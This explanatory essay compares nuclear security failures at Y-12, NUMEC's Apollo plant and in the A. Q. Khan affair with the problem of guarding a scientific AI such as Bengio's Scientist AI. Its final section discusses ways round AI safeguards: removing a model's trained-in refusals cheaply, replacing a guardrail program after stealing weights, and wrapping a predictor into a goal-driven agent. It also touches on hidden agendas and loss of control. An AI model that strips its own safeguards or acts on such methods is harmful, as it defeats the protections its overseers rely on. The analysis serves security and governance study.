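One important camera had also been out of service for about six months. Another security feature would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone, but it had been broken for an unknown length of time. The site had a growing backlog of repairs. Guards went to look in person whenever a device failed, and this stopgap became routine. The security contractor had reduced patrols to save money. The government had also dropped an extra barrier from the plans for the building, although officials disagreed about whether cost was the reason.

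Government officials received a daily list of faulty equipment, but they believed they could not order repairs while the contractor had a stopgap in place. Y-12's official security ratings were high, partly because they relied on the contractors' self-assessments. In May 2012 a government review found that the site was very likely to detect intruders, but it examined only the alarm system and not whether a response would follow, which Sandia's calculation also includes.

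After the break-in, Y-12 repaired the critical equipment, added barriers and worked to reduce false alarms. The government put the guards under the company that ran the rest of the site and threatened to end that company's contract. On 29 August, an inspector examining the guard force found a copy of the next day's test in a patrol vehicle. Supervisors had shared the questions and answers with the guards due to take it. They denied any intention to cheat. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) found that denial hard to believe. By 2015 Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on security upgrades but still lacked a comprehensive way to manage its security systems, according to an audit quoted in POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*.

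As at Luch, the NPT did not require IAEA safeguards. They would not have helped anyway, because the protesters took nothing and inspectors would have found all the uranium in place.

### What security culture means

The Y-12 guards had rules, alarms and weapons but used them badly. The site lacked what specialists call nuclear security culture. Under the amended Convention, organisations should give priority to that culture.

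The IAEA's model of security culture, set out in its 2008 guide *Nuclear Security Culture*, starts from a shared belief that a credible threat exists and that security matters. Managers are meant to act on that belief by setting clear standards, paying for training and repairs, and welcoming reports of problems. Staff are meant to follow procedures, stay alert and report anything odd, including colleagues' behaviour. A site can assess its culture by surveying and interviewing staff, reading its own records and watching people at work, then repeat the assessment to see what has changed. The IAEA's *Preventive Measures for Nuclear and Other Radioactive Material out of Regulatory Control* explains that the agency's security guidance does not bind states.

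Belief in a credible threat is hard to keep up because daily experience contradicts it. Suppose a site has ten false alarms a day and one real intrusion in twenty years. Its guards will hear about 73,000 false alarms for each real one, so a guard who assumes an alarm is false will almost always be right. Managers can change that ratio by staging intrusions, whereas telling guards to take the threat seriously leaves it the same. With one unannounced staged intrusion a week, about one alarm in 70 will need a full response. If managers also halve the number of false alarms, it will be about one in 35.

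Bad habits can also disable several layers of protection at once. In the invented store used earlier to explain Sandia's method, the outer alarms gave a 90 percent chance of interrupting the thieves, and the whole system was 72 percent effective. If guards ignored half of all alarms, deciding about each one separately, the chance of interruption would drop to 55 percent and effectiveness to 44 percent. If instead half of the shifts ignored every alarm, effectiveness would be only 36 percent, because a shift that ignored the first alarm would also ignore the second. Roger Johnston, the seals specialist from Los Alamos, who had only read about the Pelindaba raid and discussed it with colleagues, called it a classic failure of layered security, in which people feel safe because there are so many layers.

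### Does culture explain the failures?

Blaming a break-in on bad security culture can easily become circular, because the break-in itself may be the only evidence that the culture was bad. Until July 2012, Y-12's ratings suggested that its culture was good. Even afterwards, the inspector general wrote only that "some observers" saw a culture problem and that unjustified confidence might have led to complacency. His report also describes causes that don't depend on culture, such as tight budgets, too few maintenance workers and separate contracts for guards and equipment.

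The concept of security culture is useful only if it can identify weak sites before anyone breaks in. At Y-12, there were signs of weakness before the break-in. In 2004 the inspector general reported that two guards had seen the scenarios for a performance test in advance, and that he had information about improper conduct in such tests going back to the mid-1980s. In 2005 he found that guards were spending about 40 percent less time on combat refresher training than planned, and that some had signed for training they had not received. These reports gave reason to doubt the site's high ratings, and the leaked test of August 2012 fits the same pattern.

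Y-12 also compares badly with Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas under the same department. Pantex classed its cameras as critical equipment, while Y-12 gave its cameras a lower priority. Officials told the inspector general that sites like Pantex usually repaired critical equipment within 24 hours, although he did not verify this. The difference in priority could have been seen before the break-in without asking anyone about their attitudes.

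This evidence is suggestive, but investigators studied Y-12 because its security had failed. Other sites may have had equally bad reports but no intruders. Camp and Williams, in *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation*, say that too few insider cases are public to establish what causes them, and the same problem affects claims about culture.

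Culture is a weaker explanation for Luch, because the plant had no detector and good habits could not have replaced one. But culture may help explain why nobody had installed one. Smirnov said that before 1992 the idea of stealing uranium had never occurred to anyone at the plant, where whole families worked and the pay was good. If he is right, the staff's honesty had protected the uranium for years but had also made detectors and searches seem unnecessary, so the plant had nothing else to rely on when inflation ruined the staff's pay.

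Culture is therefore a useful explanation when it means behaviour we can measure in advance, such as how long repairs take or how many alarms guards check in person. Surveys are weaker evidence, since guards who are given test answers beforehand can also work out what a survey is meant to show. Mock attacks are harder to fake if the guards do not know the plan. According to the US-Korea Institute volume, mock attackers in a 2008 exercise at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, obtained fissile material before anyone stopped them.

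### Safeguards culture

Some specialists want a matching idea for the IAEA's inspections. Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, argue that a safeguards culture already exists but nobody has formally recognised it. They mean a shared effort by the IAEA, governments, industry and civil society to keep nuclear energy peaceful, rather than the habits of a single plant.

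Before 1991, the culture of IAEA inspectors consisted largely of knowing the agency's written criteria and procedures. The reforms after Iraq also required inspectors to weigh many kinds of information rather than rely mainly on measurements.

Security culture and safeguards culture can conflict, because guards learn to suspect strangers, while safeguards require staff to be open with foreign inspectors. A plant needs staff who can do both. Bytchkov and Carlson accept that peaceful use depends mainly on each state's commitment, which better habits among plant staff cannot create.

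Their version is also harder to test. They define safeguards culture to include the political, ethical, legal and technical achievements of human society in keeping nuclear energy peaceful, and it is hard to imagine a failure that this wouldn't cover. Their history of inspection is more specific but mostly about rules. After Iraq, changing the inspectors' instructions and legal powers was a more direct remedy than changing their attitudes.

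### Protection against insiders

Almost all known thefts of nuclear material have involved an insider, according to *Insider Threat to Nuclear and Radiological Materials* (2012), a US government fact sheet. The usual defences are vetting, the two-person rule and separation of duties. Luch lacked the last two, and vetting would probably not have stopped Smirnov.

Vetting means checking people's records, finances and contacts before giving them access. It can exclude someone with an obvious problem, but it only covers their situation at the time of the check. Smirnov was a respected employee with decades of service when inflation changed his circumstances. Repeated checks might have revealed that he was short of money, but so were most of his colleagues. Vetting also cannot rule out coercion. Kikuchi (2017), in *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material*,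 points out that anyone with access could become an insider if terrorists took their family hostage.

Managers also tend to trust people they like. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* calls this the halo effect and warns that guards can be thieves. In one database, guards were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts from guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Hiring more guards therefore gives more people an opportunity to steal.

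Under the two-person rule, a thief must find an accomplice or deceive a witness. If one employee in 1,000 would steal, and managers pair people at random, only one pair in a million would consist of two thieves. But an economic crisis like Russia's affects everyone at once. If it made one employee in 50 willing to steal, one random pair in 2,500 would be two thieves, and thieves who can choose their partners could pair up more often than that. The rule can also fail in a more ordinary way, when an honest partner isn't paying attention. *Insider Threat* (Edwards, Scott and Rodger, 2018), a paper from Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory, warns against relying too heavily on vetting and on rules of this kind.

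Smirnov both handled the uranium and kept its accounts. Separating these duties would have made his theft riskier, but perhaps not risky enough to deter him, because even an accurate record would have shown a loss within the 3 percent that Luch accepted. Separation of duties works only if the plant also investigates small losses.

Kikuchi, a former executive director of Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, therefore wants near-real-time accountancy, with smaller balance areas than safeguards use. He cites Britain's THORP reprocessing plant, where accounting differences revealed an unsuspected leak of plutonium solution, but only after a long time. Smirnov removed about 55 grams at a time on average, and even frequent balances would reliably detect a loss that small only if their measurement error were below about 17 grams.

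### What the trafficking database can and cannot show

The IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* is the main international record of nuclear and other radioactive material that has gone missing or been found where it should not be. By the end of 2025 it listed 4,626 incidents since 1993, reported by 145 states, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Of these, 359 probably involved trafficking or malicious use, 68 percent probably did not, and it is unknown whether the other 24 percent did. In 2024 states reported 147 incidents, three of which probably involved trafficking or malicious use, according to the IAEA (2025).

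Only 14 percent of the incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. The rest mainly involved radioactive sources from industry and medicine, or contaminated goods. The database includes 730 thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Figures in Nuclear Engineering International imply that about 400 of them happened during transport, and that the material is still missing in roughly 240 of those cases. Most seizures of material that could be used in weapons involved only grams, and the last one involving kilograms was in 1994.

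These figures are a minimum, because states decide what to report and a theft embarrasses the government that failed to prevent it. The IAEA sorts incidents by motive using the information the reporting state supplies. According to the US-Korea Institute volume, it cannot investigate independently or settle contradictions in a state's account. A rise in reports may come from more thefts, or from better detectors and more honest governments.

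The database also cannot show how many thefts went unnoticed. Atomic Archive reproduces an older count of 17 confirmed incidents involving highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The true number would be about 21 if the authorities had discovered 80 percent of all such incidents, and 85 if they had discovered 20 percent. Nobody can work out the discovery rate by counting the known cases. Luch is a reason to fear that the rate is low, because the plant never noticed its loss. The next two cases in Atomic Archive's list also came to light through police investigations.

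The known thieves may also differ from those who were never caught. The IAEA finds that most traffickers are opportunists with little planning or skill, usually motivated by money. But a thief who has to look for a buyer must show the material to strangers, some of whom may be police officers or informers. Smirnov had no buyer, and the police caught him while he was carrying uranium to Moscow to look for one. A thief working for a government would already have a buyer and would be much less likely to appear in the database.

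## Theft for a state: the Apollo uranium and A. Q. Khan's centrifuge designs

In the 1960s, enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs went missing from a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, and some American officials came to believe that someone had stolen it for a foreign government. A decade later, in the Netherlands, the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan gained access to the designs of uranium centrifuges and took what he had learned to Pakistan.

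### The missing uranium at Apollo

The chemist Zalman Shapiro founded the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) in 1957. Its Apollo plant, licensed by the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), made fuel for naval reactors and an experimental nuclear rocket, using uranium owned by the AEC. The AEC had decided in 1955 not to write accounting and security rules for such companies, according to a review for Congress by the General Accounting Office (1967). It expected them to guard the uranium as "prudent businessmen" because they had to pay for whatever they lost, and it relied on criminal penalties to deter theft.

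That policy gave a careless company a reason to improve, but it was a weak deterrent to a foreign government. In 1965 the AEC found that 53 kg of uranium-235 was missing from the rocket contract, and NUMEC owed about $735,000 for it. At that price, a significant quantity (25 kg) cost about $350,000, which a state that wanted a bomb could easily have covered.

The AEC then sent a team to add up all the losses since the plant opened. Published accounts give very different totals, partly because they stop at different dates and partly because some leave out the losses the AEC could explain. The figures below come from the General Accounting Office and from Mattson, in *The NUMEC Affair*, a collection of declassified documents.

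| Counted up to | Uranium-235 missing | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 1965 | 178 kg | 84.2 kg that the AEC put down to known kinds of loss, and 93.8 kg that it could not explain |
| December 1966 | About 260 kg | Explained and unexplained losses together, about 1.2 percent of all the uranium-235 received |
| End of 1968 | 269 kg | The gap between the books and the stock |
| 1978, when production ended | 463 kg | The same gap before the clean-up of the plant, which reduced it to 337 kg |

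NUMEC said the missing uranium had been lost as waste. It called the rocket work "an extremely dirty and dusty process", and the government's main contractor agreed that nobody had comparable experience with it. Uranium dust collected in air filters, and the company had about 700 used ones in storage. It had also buried rubbish that it believed held very little uranium, but when it dug up two of the burial pits in 1965, it recovered about 7.4 kg. The AEC's team thought the total loss was larger than at similar plants, but not unexpectedly so.

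The later clean-up gives this explanation some support. Workers recovered 95 kg of uranium-235 and estimated that another 31 kg was stuck in the walls and floors, so about 27 percent of the missing uranium had never left the plant. Thomas (2017) suggests in *Nuclear material doled out 'like it was candy' 50 years ago* that more may lie in the company's old waste dump. But nobody has found the remaining 337 kg, which is more than 13 significant quantities.

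### Why the books could not settle it

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is calculated by subtraction, so a kilogram lost down the drain affects it as much as a kilogram smuggled abroad. To tell them apart, the AEC had to estimate how much uranium the plant had wasted, and it based that estimate on NUMEC's own records. A company hiding a theft could have overstated its waste, while a careless one could have understated it and made the unexplained loss look too large. In 1966 the AEC found evidence of carelessness, as NUMEC was not recording uranium that escaped through its chimneys and drains.

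NUMEC had also moved uranium between contracts without approval, so uranium from one job could hide a shortage on another. The General Accounting Office found that nobody could use the accounts to trace a loss to a particular job, part of the plant or period. Without knowing when or where a loss occurred, investigators could not list who had been on duty.

AEC staff admitted to their commissioners in February 1966 that their accounting system rested on "a presumption of honesty" and might miss a systematic diversion if the company was colluding with a foreign government. Charles Keller, who oversaw the AEC's checks on the plant's accounts, later told the FBI that he blamed sloppy work. He added that if he were the thief, he would want just such careless handling and accounts like NUMEC's. Bad bookkeeping is therefore poor evidence for either carelessness or theft, because it would be expected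 in both cases.

Guards could not settle the question either. Altman, Hockert and Quinn (1980) report in *A Safeguards Case Study of the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation* that a special inspection in 1966 found that the plant's security met the AEC's standards for such material. Those standards covered measures such as fences, locks and patrols, which do little to stop a manager who can sign a shipping order. Gilinsky and Mattson (2014) write in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* that NUMEC regularly sent nuclear goods to Israel and that the AEC did not check the shipments.

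### The case against Israel

Suspicion fell on Israel because it had a secret weapons programme and because Shapiro had close ties to its officials. In September 1968 four Israelis with links to intelligence visited Apollo, among them Rafi Eitan, who later handled the spy Jonathan Pollard. NUMEC told the AEC that the visitors had discussed plutonium-powered generators. The visit shows how good the company's contacts were, but nearly all of the 1960s loss had been recorded before it took place.

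A former employee told the FBI in 1980 that one night in early 1965 he had seen colleagues load canisters of the kind used for highly enriched uranium onto a lorry, and that the shipping order gave Israel as the destination. He said a manager had threatened to fire him if he talked. The date he gave fits the discovery of the shortage, but he spoke 15 years later, after the plant's next owner had dismissed him, and no released document confirms his story.

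The most important evidence is independent of NUMEC's records and staff. In 1968 the CIA reportedly found traces of 97.7 percent enriched uranium near Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear programme. Only a plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, enriched uranium to that level, and only for naval fuel, which NUMEC processed. The United States had legally supplied Israel with highly enriched uranium, but at 93 percent. If the report is correct, American naval uranium reached Israel without permission. On their own, the traces would identify the plant that enriched the uranium, but not the company that lost it or how much reached Israel.

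The public cannot check the report because the CIA has released none of the operational files behind its conclusions, and what is known about the samples comes from officials' recollections of briefings. In 1978 two government inspectors told Glenn Seaborg, a former AEC chairman, about Portsmouth uranium found in Israel, but also said that nobody with a scientific background believed Shapiro had diverted any.

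The declassified files show that the early inquiries were weak. In June 1966 the FBI interviewed Shapiro about his business with Israel but did not ask about the missing uranium. No one ordered the bureau to investigate the disappearance until the attorney general did in 1976. Shapiro, who died in 2016, denied any diversion and was never charged. The files also show that senior officials took the CIA's view seriously. In 1977 a White House aide called the agency's case "persuasive, though not conclusive". The next week, President Carter's national security adviser wrote of trying to keep attention on technical arguments and "away from the CIA's information".

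The files do not settle whether any uranium went to Israel. Congress's auditors looked again in 1978 and could not determine whether any had, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*. But Victor Gilinsky, a former commissioner of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, puts Israeli theft "in the beyond-a-reasonable-doubt category" in *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored*. The published evidence supports a strong suspicion but not that verdict, because its most important part is second-hand. Releasing the CIA's sample results might resolve the question.

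If managers did send the uranium to Israel, the case was both a diversion and a theft. NUMEC held the uranium lawfully and would have put it to a forbidden use, and the American government, which owned it, would have been the victim. IAEA inspectors were not involved. Most of the uranium went missing before the NPT took effect, the treaty would not have required safeguards at Apollo any more than at Y-12, and Israel has never joined it. Any inspector at Apollo would have been checking whether the American government was cheating.

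### Khan in Amsterdam and Almelo

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, and their company, Urenco, had a plant in the Dutch town of Almelo. FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm, worked on the centrifuges as a subcontractor. It employed Khan, a Pakistani who had studied in Europe, from May 1972 to December 1975, according to Expatica. Norman Lamont, a British minister, told the House of Commons that FDO also briefly lent Khan to the Almelo plant as a translator (Hansard, 1979).

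A colleague named Veerman became suspicious of Khan and repeatedly warned FDO's management. The firm ignored him and he lost his job, according to a member of the lower house of the Dutch parliament, which debated the affair in January 2006. In 1975 a security official at the economics ministry had Khan taken off centrifuge work. A limited inquiry found no grounds to do more, and Khan left for Pakistan around the end of that year.

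Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the Dutch did not arrest Khan because the CIA had asked them to let him go so that it could follow him, Dawn reports. Piet Hein Donner, the justice minister in 2006, knew of no evidence for this. He said prosecutors needed hard evidence and had only suspicions until 1979, when they learned that Pakistan was building an enrichment plant. Lubbers was well placed to know, but he was speaking from memory 30 years later. Donner's explanation is plausible without any CIA involvement, since there was no missing material to prove that Khan had taken anything.

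A secret Dutch report of 1979 concluded that Khan had been able to gather all of FDO's knowledge of centrifuges, according to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a Dutch archive on nuclear power. The much milder version that parliament received in 1980 said that nobody could prove Khan had deliberately taken or passed on secrets, but that Pakistan had plausibly obtained sensitive knowledge through him and saved considerable time.

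The prosecution achieved little. The authorities did not issue an arrest warrant for Khan because they could not have him extradited. A court convicted him in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years, but a higher court quashed the verdict because the summons had gone to an address where he did not live. The prosecutors decided against a retrial because they did not expect Pakistan to extradite him, and closed the case in 1986. According to the member of parliament who spoke up for Veerman, Khan later visited the Netherlands several times, sometimes with official permission. The court file has since disappeared. Donner thought clerks had probably destroyed it under routine rules, but they had kept no record of doing so.

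### From one buyer to a network

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and by then Khan was also supplying other countries. Kernenergie in Nederland recounts that in February 2004 he confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993. Pakistan put him under house arrest, which also kept American officials and the IAEA from questioning him. Dutch ministers had admitted about two weeks earlier that the enrichment technology found in Iran appeared to be Urenco's from the 1970s. The Iranian centrifuges that inspectors can no longer count are therefore based partly on work done in the Netherlands.

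Khan also needed parts, and he knew from his time in the Netherlands which companies made them. A Dutch business friend, Henk Slebos, supplied him for decades and said on television that he agreed in principle with Pakistan having a bomb. In 2005 a court sentenced Slebos to a year in prison, with eight months suspended, and fined him €100,000 for export offences. Dutch law had no separate offence of helping another country to build a nuclear weapon.

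### Nothing missing from the stock

Khan was an insider with a pass and a job that required him to read confidential papers, so he did not have to get past the guards. Radiation and metal detectors at the exits would not react to a notebook or to what an engineer remembers.

Safeguards in the Netherlands are meant to show whether the Dutch have diverted their own nuclear material, which they had not done. Khan took centrifuge designs for Pakistan, so even a perfect inspection at Almelo would have found all the uranium in place and no material unaccounted for. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material came too late for Khan's theft, and would not have covered it anyway, because a centrifuge drawing is not nuclear material.

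Stolen information is also harder to recover than stolen uranium. Police returned Luch's uranium, which left Smirnov with nothing to sell. Nobody can take back a design in this way, because the thief may have kept a copy, and the same would be true of copied model weights. Khan could sell the same knowledge to three countries and still have all of it himself. It is also uncertain what he took. Expatica reports that he left with secret blueprints, but Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the Dutch economics minister in 2006, thought he probably had not. If uranium had been stolen, uncertainty about the amount would mean uncertainty about how many bombs the thief could make. Uncertainty about the blueprints matters less, because an expert who had worked on the project for three years could remember much of what was valuable about it.

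### The measures that could have worked

Under a 1970 agreement among the three governments, citizens of any other country could see confidential information only if the governments' joint committee approved. Lamont told the Commons that nobody had asked the committee about Khan. Brinkhorst argued in 2006 that people had not regarded centrifuges as a proliferation risk until the early 1970s, and Donner warned against judging with hindsight. Both points are fair when applied to the police, who had little evidence, but they do little to excuse Khan's access, because the governments had agreed on the rule two years before FDO hired him.

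Vetting Khan as an individual might have found nothing in 1972. Tam Dalyell, who raised the affair in the House of Commons, believed that Khan had come to Europe as a genuine researcher and changed his purpose in the mid-1970s. The committee's rule applied to nationality, so it did not depend on judging his intentions. This made the rule harder to evade but also crude. When a Dutch member of parliament proposed keeping students and researchers from distrusted countries out of sensitive subjects, Brinkhorst objected that a ban based on NPT membership would exclude Indians, whose skills the Netherlands needed.

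Limiting employees to the information their own work requires, known as need to know, protects secrets even when vetting fails. A metallurgist needs to know about metals but not about every other part of the machine or who supplies it. The secret report's finding that Khan could gather everything FDO knew suggests that the firm had few such limits. Translation is an exception because a translator has to read the whole document, so a project that takes need to know seriously would give that work only to fully cleared staff.

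Someone also has to act on a warning. FDO could easily dismiss a colleague's suspicion, whereas a shortage of uranium would have forced it to investigate. The Dutch government then failed to tell its partners about the breach, although the 1970 agreement required it to, and Britain received the first findings only in June 1979.

Export controls can still help after designs have been stolen. Pakistan had little industry of its own, so it bought equipment abroad, often legally because the goods also had ordinary industrial uses. In November 1978 Britain began to require export licences for one such type of electrical equipment, and in early 1979 it added components. Dalyell argued that an earlier Dutch warning would have made officials suspicious of Pakistan's orders sooner. He was probably right, since the first controls came almost three years after Khan left. But Britain imposed them before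 it had the Dutch findings, so a licensing office can obstruct a secret programme without knowing that anyone has stolen a design.

Sellers can still be deceived about who will use the goods. Philips supplied parts for cooling machines to a chemical company in Islamabad, believing that it was the final customer, and nobody asked until much later whether the company was a front for Khan. European governments have since gained the power to block a sale of unlisted goods if they suspect the buyer. Brinkhorst told parliament in 2006 that hardly anyone still tried to buy the most advanced equipment from the West, and that the remaining danger was technology passing through other countries. Dutch export officials have no control over sales between other countries, such as one from Pakistan to Libya.

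## What the custodian of a scientific AI holds

Khan took information out of the Netherlands, and nearly everything of value in a scientific AI is information too. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has proposed one called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it would explain the world without acting in it. Bengio and his colleagues want it to speed up research, check the actions that other AI systems propose, and help people build more powerful AI safely.

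A powerful Scientist AI is still a plan. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, had raised about $35 million by April 2026, but a model as large as the leading companies' would cost billions, according to a summary of his interview with Robert Wiblin. LawZero hopes to prove the idea with small models and then persuade companies to pay for large ones. The eventual custodian may therefore be a company or a government.

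### Theories and probabilities

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data and gives each a weight. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates how probable Y is by averaging over the theories:

P(Y | X) = sum over all theories of (weight of the theory × probability of Y given X under that theory)

Suppose a chemist asks whether a new compound is poisonous. One theory has a weight of 0.7 and puts the chance at 2 percent, and a rival with a weight of 0.3 puts it at 60 percent. The answer is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.194, or about 19 percent. A system that picked the likelier theory would report 2 percent. Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the sum.

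A theory gains weight by predicting the data well and by being short. Each extra bit in its description halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Bengio and his co-authors expect this to count against any theory with a hidden agenda, because the agenda takes extra bits to describe and does nothing to explain the data.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version from LawZero and calls the part that gives probabilities the Predictor. An Explainer proposes intermediate statements, like the steps in a sketch of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. Before training, software labels most text as somebody's claim and reserves factual wording for things like measurements, proofs and hypotheses. If people write on a thousand web pages that the Earth is flat, the Predictor has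 to explain why they write this, and the best explanation is that they hold a false belief. The paper lists requirements for the labelling software but leaves the algorithm for later.

### Why a system without goals is still dangerous in human hands

Bengio and his co-authors think dangerous agency needs three things: intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. A Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have few ways of acting and no goals. It would be trained only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data, and nothing that happens after it gives an answer would feed back into the training. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, Bengio compares it to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not people respond sensibly.

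LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) turns this into an argument about probability. To cause serious harm by itself, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in many separate answers in a coordinated way, which its training does not push it to do. As a rough illustration, suppose the harm required 20 answers to be wrong in the same direction, each with a one in ten chance. If the errors were independent, all 20 would happen together once in 10²⁰ cases. This calculation would not hold if the errors had a common cause, such as training data that someone had tampered with. The paper therefore assumes that nobody has tampered with the data, and someone in the custodian's organisation would have to ensure this. It describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

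None of this restrains the person asking the questions. A predictor indifferent to consequences would estimate which mutations help a virus spread as accurately as which drugs stop it. Its honesty would also help a poisoner, who could rely on its answers. Plutonium has no goals either, yet governments still need both safeguards and physical protection to control what people do with it.

A user can also supply the goal that the Predictor lacks. A short program could list possible actions, ask the Predictor how likely each one is to achieve what the user wants, carry out the best, and describe the result in the next question. Repeating these steps turns a question-answering system into an agent, with the goal stored in the program around it. Wiblin notes that critics used to raise this as an objection to the whole plan. Bengio now sees it as a way to build useful agents, and he hopes to extend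 the mathematical guarantees to them. But those guarantees would cover only goals that nobody intended, so they would not stop a malicious user from giving the agent a harmful goal.

The design does include a barrier, called a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding program uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of harm compared with giving none. It measures the rise as a difference in natural logarithms and withholds the answer if the difference exceeds a threshold. Suppose the chance of harm is one in a million without the answer and one in 10,000 with it. The odds rise about a hundredfold, which is 4.6 on this scale. A threshold of 2.3, which allows roughly a tenfold rise, would block the answer, and a threshold of 5 would let it through. Bengio says society should choose the threshold, but in practice whoever runs the program sets it and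 can change it without changing the model.

### Bengio on misuse and control

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that people might use a Scientist AI to design biological weapons, improve explosives, write propaganda tailored to an election or plan how to suppress an opposition. They also warn that somebody might turn the system into an unguarded agent for military or economic purposes. They propose a guardrail against such uses but add that technology alone cannot remove any of these risks, so laws, regulation and treaties are also needed. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues put deliberate misuse outside the scope of their safety argument.

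Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, names three kinds of catastrophe: destruction by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to AI systems acting on their own. Physical protection deals mostly with weak actors, and safeguards with strong ones. Loss of control has no nuclear counterpart and is the danger a Scientist AI is designed to reduce. By April 2026, Bengio thought people were probably more likely to use AI to build a dictatorship than to lose control of it, partly because he now saw a technical way to avoid losing control by accident.

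Bengio's ideas about who should be in charge cover both LawZero and advanced AI in general. LawZero has a board chaired by Maria Eitel, the founder of the Nike Foundation, and its members include the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that the board's job includes keeping the work from becoming "a tool of domination". For advanced AI in general, Bengio wants a coalition of countries, at first democratic ones, that would promise to develop it safely, share the benefits and not use it to dominate others. According to Wiblin's summary, he wants a coalition because a single company or government is too easily captured.

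The board can decide whom LawZero works with, but it has no power over a company that reads the published papers and trains its own model. The coalition would deal with that problem more directly. With ten governments in control, one bad leader could do less harm, but if each government insisted on holding its own copy of the model, thieves could steal it from any of ten places.

### Four things to guard

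The custodian holds the AI's weights, the methods used to train it, the power to decide who may ask it questions, and a growing store of its answers. The table includes plutonium for comparison.

| | Can someone copy it? | Can the custodian count it? | Can the custodian recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | No | Yes, within measurement error | Yes, if police find it |
| Model weights | Yes, exactly | Only the copies it authorised | No, because a thief may have made more |
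| Training methods | Yes, even from memory | No | No |
| The right to ask questions | Yes, if a user shares a password | Yes, by account and by question | Yes, but only for future questions |
| Stored answers | Yes | Only those in its own files | No |

**Weights.** Whoever has the weights can also remove restrictions that training built into the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), an analysis of models that anyone may download, cites an experiment in which researchers removed a chatbot's trained-in refusals with ten examples, for less than $0.20. A thief who stole a Scientist AI's weights would not need to do that, because the threshold for withholding answers is in the surrounding program, and the thief could write a new program without one.

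**Training methods.** LawZero has published its theory because it wants companies to adopt it. A custodian could still keep the engineering secret, including the labelling software that the 2026 paper leaves open, but history suggests that such secrets do not last. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports what Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project: even with security as tight as at wartime Los Alamos, the key ideas of an AI project would leak, and rivals would stay close behind. A thief with little money would gain less from the methods than from the weights, though, because using the methods means paying for the whole training run.

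**The right to ask questions** is the only asset on the list that the custodian can take back, and only in part, because closing an account does not erase what the user has learned. A user who asks enough questions can also train another model on the answers to imitate the original, which gives the user something like a partial copy.

**Stored answers.** An answer may be the most dangerous item the custodian holds, because nobody needs a computer to use it. A Scientist AI can also return its chain of supporting statements, so the archive would contain explanations as well as probabilities. A log of the answers that the guardrail withheld would put the most harmful ones in one place. The questions are also sensitive because they show what each user is working on.

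### Weights beside plutonium

Model weights, like fissile material, are hard to make, and a thief who copies them avoids a training run that may have cost billions. The two differ in other ways, most of which favor the thief.

Copying leaves the original where it was. A custodian with three authorised copies could try the equation for material unaccounted for:

3 copies at the start + 0 received − 0 sent out − 3 at the end = 0

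The result stays at zero even after someone has made a thousand copies of the AI. More accurate measurement helps at a reprocessing plant, but it would not help here, because the custodian still has the AI and has lost only exclusive possession of it.

The weights emit no radiation for a detector at an exit to pick up, and a drive holding them looks like any other drive. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would fill two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, or would take about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A transfer that large might attract attention, but only if somebody is watching for it.

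Smirnov's 1.5 kg of uranium was far too little for a bomb. A thief who wants an AI's weights also needs a minimum amount, a complete or nearly complete file, but can collect it in pieces over months. One successful theft can then supply any number of buyers, because further copies cost almost nothing. A thief who wants only the AI's answers doesn't need to collect any minimum amount.

Stolen plutonium stays usable for thousands of years. Stolen model weights lose value as newer models overtake them, so a custodian has some hope that a theft will matter less in five years. But a correct method for making a pathogen more contagious does not go out of date as weights do.

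The custodian's main advantage is that a thief needs computing power to use a stolen model. Large models need many specialised chips, and Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 percent. A criminal gang that steals a frontier model may therefore have nowhere to run it. But the gang could try to rent chips by the hour, which no one can do with a reprocessing plant, and running a model takes much less computing power than training it.

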